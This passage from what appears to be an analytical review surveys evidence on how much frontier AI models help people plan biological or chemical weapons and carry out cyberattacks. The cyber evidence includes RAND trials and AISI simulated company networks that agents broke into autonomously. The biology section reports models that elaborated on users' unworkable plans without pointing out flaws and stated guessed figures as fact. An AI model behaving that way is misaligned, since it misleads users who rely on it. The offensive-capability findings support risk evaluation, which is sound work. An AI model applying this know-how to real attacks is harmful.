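Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, without a biologist. The protocols the model wrote averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for people with doctorates who used it. The bottleneck Zhang and colleagues found among novices may therefore also affect trained biologists working outside their specialty.

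In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. All ten had access to the model, so there was no control group against which to measure uplift. Outside experts judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan would work. They found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws.

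Specialists who tested the model did better, and most reached a plan they thought had only narrow gaps. They also rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, 3 that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it was comparable to consulting a world-leading one. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic judged all uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. That baseline makes sense for tracking the total effect of AI, but it doesn't show how much a new model adds to those already on sale.

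### Generalists who matched specialists

The evidence that most worried Anthropic about Mythos 5 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

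Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams is a very small sample for that conclusion. If generalist and specialist teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so we don't know how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is the graders' opinion.

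Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, but Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises make it fairly likely that a capable model narrows the gap between a general biologist and a specialist on a written plan, but they can't establish that the gap has closed.

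The specialists still noticed things the others missed, including a trade-off the model had not mentioned. Across its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried errors forward. The model also gave optimistic plans that it revised only when someone objected, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses.

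These weaknesses are the main reason Anthropic classifies its models as below CB-2. It described the decision for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and responded by restricting advanced biology on Claude Fable 5, the version of the same model for general use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, because too many harmless requests were triggering them, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again classified the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, and reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1.

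The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, followed the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report in its exercises had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The 40 to 95 days in the crop exercise were for a different task, so the lower number here doesn't mean that the newer model was less useful. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what score would have put it above, and doubts that tests of this kind would reveal a dangerous change in advance.

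That criticism is fair. Anthropic publishes scoring scales and some benchmarks of notable performance, but its final decision also depends on judgements about creativity and strategy that have no fixed pass mark. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published in September 2026, also agrees with Anthropic's verdict but objects to how Anthropic reached it. The review estimates that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for publishing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had examined other risks. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has tested the designs in a laboratory, so the graders' opinions about feasibility are unconfirmed.

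### Few experts, many novices

Some researchers think that helping experts matters more than helping novices, because experts start much closer to success. Experts also have access to laboratories and materials. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed better on chemistry tasks when the user had more expertise, and it called Mythos Preview a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic has disclosed that several scientists and state-backed groups have already used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research.

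Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small chance of success for each novice could add up to more danger, depending on their chances without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 experts would each have a 10% chance of success if they tried, and that a million novices would each have a 0.01% chance. If everyone tried, about 1,000 experts and 100 novices would succeed. Doubling everyone's chances would add 1,000 successful experts but only 100 successful novices. To add 1,000 successful novices, AI would have to multiply their chances by 11.

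The balance changes if AI can raise novices' chance of success to even 1%, since 10,000 of them would then succeed. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to produce so large an increase, but it can't show whether later models could. The calculation also assumes that the same share of each group would want to cause harm, and nobody knows whether that is true.

People with some training fall between the two groups and may matter most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university biology could gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies, and that experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic's crop exercises fit this, since the generalists had doctorates but lacked the relevant specialty. People with some training also far outnumber specialists and already know how to work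 in a laboratory.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish lone individuals from organised groups, which can share skills and equipment, and from insiders, who can get past a facility's access checks. States may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but a modest improvement to a large programme could still have serious effects.

All the trials of experts described here ended with written answers or plans. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues discusses the laboratory trial with novices, but no trial that compared trained biologists in a wet lab with and without AI. It also describes systems that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, and others that directed laboratory robots. These successes show that AI can contribute to real experiments, but not how the researchers would have done without it.

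The most important gap in the biological evidence is probably how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. It might help them more than novices, because they have much less trouble with manual technique and with recognising bad advice. It might also help them less, because they already know the standard procedures and where to look things up.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons than on biology. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview with human experts consisted of two specialists trying the model and giving their opinions. The system card contains no chemistry trial with a control group.

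Anthropic ran a controlled trial for Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, each working alone on a written plan involving a new chemical agent. Anthropic describes the typical uplift as moderate and the gain over the control group as significant, but gives no scores for either group. The plans looked plausible, but even with the model's help the chemists could not solve the problems of physics and larger-scale production. The model also made arithmetic mistakes and gave invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

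Chemical defence specialists who tested Mythos 5 separately rated its help at or near specialist level, above the biologists' median rating. This could mean current models are more dangerous in chemistry than in biology, but there were too few raters to tell. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The median rating is 3 and the average is 2, so the overall result depends on which is used.

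Specialised models raise a separate concern. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead, and had tens of thousands of candidates within hours. A list of candidates is far from a usable weapon, and the demonstration did not compare people with and without the model.

There is hardly any public evidence about AI uplift for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's CB thresholds do not cover them. According to its contents page, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on a single page, and biological results on about ten. Much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, so outside researchers cannot set realistic tasks or mark the answers. Governments that can do both have good reason to keep the results secret. The shortage of published findings is therefore not evidence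 that the risk is small.

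## The RAND hacking trial and its repeat with AI agents

Hacking is easier to test realistically than weapons development, because participants can break into a deliberately vulnerable computer without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. RAND found little uplift that it could distinguish from chance. A month after publishing that result, it reported that newer AI had solved all of the same challenges with hardly any human help.

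### Eight hours with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in security. Only half had AI tools. The tasks involved networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities. The main ones were three attack chains, exercises in which participants had to work through an attack from start to finish.

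The AI group had access to models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Several of these were also used in the 2025 laboratory trial. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out any advice themselves.

Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for technical participants. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

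The trial was too small to measure gains of this size precisely. An even split would put about 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI). At that size, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates is about 20 points in either direction, so a gain of 18 points is compatible with no effect or a gain of almost 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of error close to 30 points.

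Too few people completed the harder exercises for a useful comparison between the groups, as with the core sequence in the laboratory trial, so the results don't measure uplift. But they do show that a chatbot from 2025 was not enough to get most people through such an attack in a working day, even if they already had technical skills.

Aguirre and colleagues also compared how quickly people finished. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only the people who finished loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI allowed weaker participants to finish when they would otherwise have failed, and they finished slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate the gain for any one person.

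Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages, which made them less efficient.

### Help with getting started

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would have improved performance throughout the chain. They suggest AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going.

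If AI taught novices the basics, it would also teach would-be attackers, and more people could begin hacking. If it mainly kept volunteers from giving up, it might matter less for someone who already has a strong reason to attack. But persistence helps attackers too, and Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for more of it.

An Austrian case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), describes how AI helped one computer science student get started in hacking. Over almost a year, she used AI agents to attempt ten capture-the-flag challenges. She had about six years' experience of running computer systems but none of hacking. Schachner and Wachter concluded that the AI lowered the first barrier by giving her an overview of an unfamiliar field and some structure for the work. The student co-wrote the paper, and her co-author already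 knew the software and its developers, so the study illustrates RAND's finding more than it tests it.

Similarly, novices with AI in the laboratory trial got further but seldom finished. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on the bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

### Do beginners gain more than experts?

RAND's figures of 18 and five points may reflect skill-levelling, where AI helps less skilled people more and so narrows the gap between them and experts. In hacking, this would mean that AI mostly adds new attackers, whereas if experts gained more, it would mainly make existing attackers more productive. Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence for skill-levelling as limited. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could finish the easiest exercise without help.

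Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran a contest in November 2025 that allows a much larger comparison. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that used no AI, on the same 36 challenges over three days. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69. Only one team solved all 36 challenges, and it used no AI. The best AI team solved 32.

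The 3.2 figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a hard challenge that very few human teams solved can raise it a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio falls among the best teams partly because a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67.

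Speed followed the opposite pattern, with the strongest teams gaining the most. Among all teams that solved a challenge, those with AI were 43% faster, but in the top 5% they were about four times as fast. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in loops. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more speed than technical participants.

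Nobody assigned the Hack The Box teams to use AI, so the AI teams may have been better to begin with. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that at another Hack The Box contest, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. Strong teams seem to have adopted agents first, so it is hard to tell how much the agents helped them.

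Together, these studies provide only weak evidence that AI narrows the skill gap between beginners and experts. AI could plausibly help more beginners reach a first success while speeding up experts more, which would increase both the number of attackers and the output of each. None of these studies is strong enough to establish that pattern.

### Under an hour, for less than $20

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, a publicly available AI agent made by Anthropic, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise provided only minimal supervision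 when a process hung.

This included the exercises that almost no one in the trial had completed. If novices could get the same results with the agent, their completion rate on the harder exercises would rise from almost zero to almost 100%. RAND had looked for differences of a few dozen percentage points at most in its trial.

However, no novices took part in the follow-up. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do these tasks, because the agent needed so little help. This is a reasonable inference, but RAND's researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when the agent was stuck. A beginner might give up or interrupt it at the wrong moment. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find the installation daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with that.

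They also saw one model build on another model's progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. RAND warns that an agent might do the same on a real system if the owner has not fully cleaned up after an earlier intruder. At least one of the runs therefore had a head start, so its time and cost may be lower than they would have been on an untouched system.

### Newer models or more autonomy

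RAND's second study used newer models than the first, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. A person using a chatbot has to describe the problem, carry out the advice and report what happened, while an agent does all of this itself.

RAND has results only for the 2025 models as chatbots and the 2026 models as agents, so the improvement could come mostly from better models, mostly from autonomy, or from the combination. To separate the two effects, it would also have needed results for the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots.

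Evidence about autonomy comes from a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant that used three Claude models. They also tested four AI agents on the same challenges, running each agent with each of the three models, for 12 combinations in total. The best combination ran for about four hours, cost less than $100 and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

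One of the three models was Claude Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants had used as a chatbot. As an agent, it scored 4,300 points at best, enough for fifth place. This suggests that some of the 2025 models could already do much more as agents than people could do with them in conversation, and that autonomy explains part of the difference between RAND's two studies. However, the challenges differed from RAND's, and each agent had up to three attempts at each one. More than half of the contestants were outside the study, so the human scores don't show what every team could do with the assistant.

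The conversations help explain why people got less out of the models. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but during it they more often handed over a whole challenge and asked for the answer. When the AI suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the result within about 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. Often they were only relaying text between the model and the computer, which an agent does faster and without leaving things out.

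People who could describe the problem well did better. The AI made errors in 42% of cases with participants who had little or no experience of using it for security, compared with 17% for AI experts. Of the participants who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for it, 64% reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of experience solved one challenge or none. However, Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges people had solved with it, so the "AI experts" may have known more about security than they reported.

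Model quality mattered at least as much as autonomy. Across the four agents, Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 49% of the challenges, compared with 35% for Opus 4.1 and 15% for the smaller and older Haiku 3.5. Autonomy helps little if the model can't recover from its own mistakes, and the agent that scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1,100 with Haiku.

This makes it difficult to tell how much each change contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better models alone would have raised the success rate on a hard exercise from 5% to 20%, that autonomy alone would have done the same, and that both together raised it to 95%. The separate gains add up to 30 percentage points, but the combined gain is 90. The other 60 points would depend on having both changes, so they couldn't be attributed to either one.

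The software around a model can matter even when the model stays the same. In the university contest, agents that could install and use whatever tools they needed did much better than agents that were built specially for capture-the-flag challenges and had a fixed or restricted set of tools. Anthropic also reports that the software real attackers build around a model is a more lasting sign of danger than their techniques.

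### Outdated on publication

On 28 May 2026, RAND published its trial, which found that AI provided little significant uplift. The follow-up, published four weeks later, describes what AI could do in April. This means that when the trial was published, a product already on sale could complete the same challenges almost by itself. The trial's finding was still correct for the people and models it had tested.

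AISI's measurements of model progress show how quickly such a result can become outdated. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025. If task length doubled every 4.7 months, the best models would have been able to complete tasks about four times as long by the time the trial was published.

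A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a hacking study in which the same model began refusing many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Another interviewee said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give a different result because they would be more familiar with AI.

A third complained about confusion between how well people use AI for a task now and how well they could use the same model after a few years of practice. RAND's trial measures the first, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, especially if the model is open-weight.

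The trial's results for people working without AI will remain a useful standard of comparison for longer, because people without AI do not improve as fast as models do. Without those results, RAND could have reported only that an agent solved some challenges, and readers would not know that almost nobody had solved the harder ones in eight hours. Evaluators could give the same tasks to each new agent, much as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest for biology.

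Even this comparison will stop being informative once every new agent solves every task. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges may be close to that point. AISI's more difficult simulated networks may not stay informative much longer either, since two models had solved the hardest one by December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Targets without defenders

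The systems in RAND's challenges had no defenders watching for intruders or trying to stop them. The results therefore show that agents can exploit a vulnerable system, but not that they could do so without someone noticing and shutting them out. AISI gives the same warning about its own tests, which don't penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of this kind also leave out any help AI gives defenders.

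How much this matters depends on the target. A bank with a security team on duty is very different from RAND's exercises, but a small business with old software and nobody checking the logs may be quite similar. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. Novices used to need a more skilled programmer to write the attack code, even when the vulnerability was already public. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a real attack in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services against devices with weak passwords.

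Still, exploiting a system is only part of a real attack. A hacking challenge is built to have a solution, but a real attacker has to find a vulnerable target and may spend days on one with no usable flaw. Many attackers also need to stay hidden long enough to steal something or demand a ransom.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests are much more complicated and expensive to build. Their success rates would also mean little without a description of the defenders, because an agent that gets past one security team might fail against a more skilled one.

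## The UK government's simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI agents simulated company networks to break into, to test whether they can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 it reported that an agent had completed one of these attacks for the first time. By December two newer models had solved a harder network in every run that finished. The tests don't measure uplift directly, because no people take part in them. But RAND's follow-up study suggested that recent agents need very little help from their users, and the less help an agent needs, the closer its results alone are to what a novice could achieve with it.

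### Inside a cyber range

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. It then began building its own cyber ranges because, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and took little account of defenders who monitor a network. Such challenges also tend to test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company network may have to combine dozens of steps across many computers, which can take human experts days or weeks.

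A range contains computers, the services that run on them, and vulnerabilities. In the early ranges, AISI's experts arranged these in a chain, so that each successful step made the next one possible. The attacker starts with access to the network, so these ranges do not test whether a model can get in from outside.

AISI had two ranges in the spring of 2026. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

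No model released before April 2026 completed every step of The Last Ones, so AISI could see these models improve only by counting the steps each one completed. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

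But the steps are not equally hard, and a model that completes two-thirds of them has probably done less than half of the work. The best single run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. A human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so measured by expert time the run was 43% complete. On these figures, an expert takes on average about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. These proportions are rough, since AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

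### Why a bigger budget helps

AISI measures computing budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent on a range uses tokens to reason, issue commands and read the replies. With a larger budget, it can examine more of the network and try another approach when one fails. A model that fails on a small budget may have run out of tokens while it was still making progress.

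In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on the range. When an agent's record of its work grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary.

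AISI found that performance on the ranges rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps on average for a given model. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. A 59% improvement on Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps would give 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model at 100 million tokens.

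If Opus 4.6 had kept gaining about six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to average all 32 steps. A newer model finished the attack with the same 100 million tokens.

Buying more tokens requires no technical skill, so an attacker with money but little training can benefit from a larger budget as much as an expert can. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results on large budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results on small budgets show what almost anyone could. They also found that newer models usually score higher on large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. Comparing models on a small fixed budget can therefore miss some of the progress between them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of budgets instead of a single number.

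### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the model that finished The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished the attack in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

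Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attacks with seven failed runs. The complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten attempts, so the failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's advantage came largely from the runs where it got past the points that stopped other models, and an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one such run.

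Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it would attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this result suggested the recent gains were not limited to one developer's models.

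Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have had nearly a one-in-five chance of getting at least six of the nine successes. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI took the results as a warning that updating an existing model can noticeably change its abilities, so an evaluation may be out of date before the developer releases a model under a new name.

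### Measuring models in expert hours

A range shows how far a model gets on one network. To track progress across many tasks, AISI uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes an expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its hacking tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the time horizon from the model's success rates.

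Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

AISI plots the time horizons of the best models of each period by release date and fits an exponential curve. If the time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). In February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate of *d* from eight months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software engineering, which makes it less likely that the trend is specific to AISI's tasks.

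Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's set contained six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview appeared only seven months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line and six tasks are a small sample, but only a large error could account for a 16-month gap. AISI left open whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

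By then the models were almost too capable for their time horizons to be measured. When a model solves nearly everything, including the longest tasks, evaluators can't tell at what length it would begin to fail. Without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it reduces the newest models' performance most, because they make the best use of extra tokens.

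The human times are also uncertain, because AISI had timed few experts on the six longest tasks and others might have been faster or slower. Some tasks that are hard for people are also easy for models, and vice versa. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which real attacks they could carry out.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the spring results by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it over five months. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and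 its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used.

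GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model seems to have been cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, which limits the comparison some news reports made between those five hours and the five months of construction. Nobody has published how long a human team would need to solve Zero Energy.

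The lack of an intended solution on Zero Energy matters more than the speed. RAND's challenges and AISI's earlier ranges all had a deliberate solution, so a model could succeed by recognising a familiar kind of flaw. On Zero Energy, the Astra models had to find one the designers had not intended. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its ranges before.

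However, all 23 successful runs took place on the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that it can solve Zero Energy reliably, with a true success rate of probably at least 78%, but they don't show what share of other networks it could break into. To estimate that share, AISI would have to run the model on many different networks, even if only once on each.

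AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the difference between no successes and complete success may exaggerate the difference in ability. AISI has not published Zero Energy results for any other company's models, so the test can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic or Google.

### A head start inside the network

AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. The models had no login details, but AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold in the network.

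The Zero Energy results therefore show that the Astra models could turn a foothold into a complete attack without human help, but not that they could have broken in from outside. The results can still be compared with those from The Last Ones, because attacks on that range also begin inside the network. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, but the unintended access probably made the two tests' starting points more alike. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

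AISI also ran all three models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to their public versions. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk hacking requests and reserves a more permissive version for security specialists it has approved. The result without safeguards is most relevant to attackers who get past the filters, misuse approved access or steal the model.

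OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target. AISI thinks its results support the rating. Because the models began with a foothold, their attacks on Zero Energy were not strictly "from start to finish", but treating the models as if they fully met the criterion is a reasonable precaution.

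The test was also harder in one respect, because the models had no internet access and could not look anything up or download tools. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and contains no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on a network like this one, but it does not reliably predict what they could do against a company with people watching its network.

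### Nobody on watch

The early ranges had no defensive software and nobody to respond to an attack. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and shut it out. AISI says its results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

A security team's effect depends partly on how long an attack takes. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an intruder each hour (an invented figure), an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about an 11% chance of finishing. The chance would rise to about 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to about 76% at the length of its fastest run. A faster model could therefore succeed more often without being better at hiding. In practice the hourly chance would vary, because a model that works quickly may set off more alarms,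 and one with evidence that it is being watched may slow down.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on separate sets of challenges, including some on evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94%. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra's large improvement over Sol on Zero Energy therefore doesn't seem to have come with a similar gain in stealth, although a model that evades detection in about half of such challenges is already a problem for a company with weak monitoring.

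Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices but is not as secure as a network can be, and the models tested on it started inside the network. Together, the two evaluations suggest that good defences still stop current models in some cases, but how often they would do so in ordinary companies is unknown.

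Ghanem's 2025 talk described plans for ranges with defensive tools, and in April 2026 AISI said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Until AISI publishes results from such a range, its tests support firm conclusions only about networks where nobody responds to an attack. Many small organisations have networks like that, at least at night and at weekends, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run could start on Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning.

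### The government's advice

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that AI's progress changes the risks for every organisation. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards.

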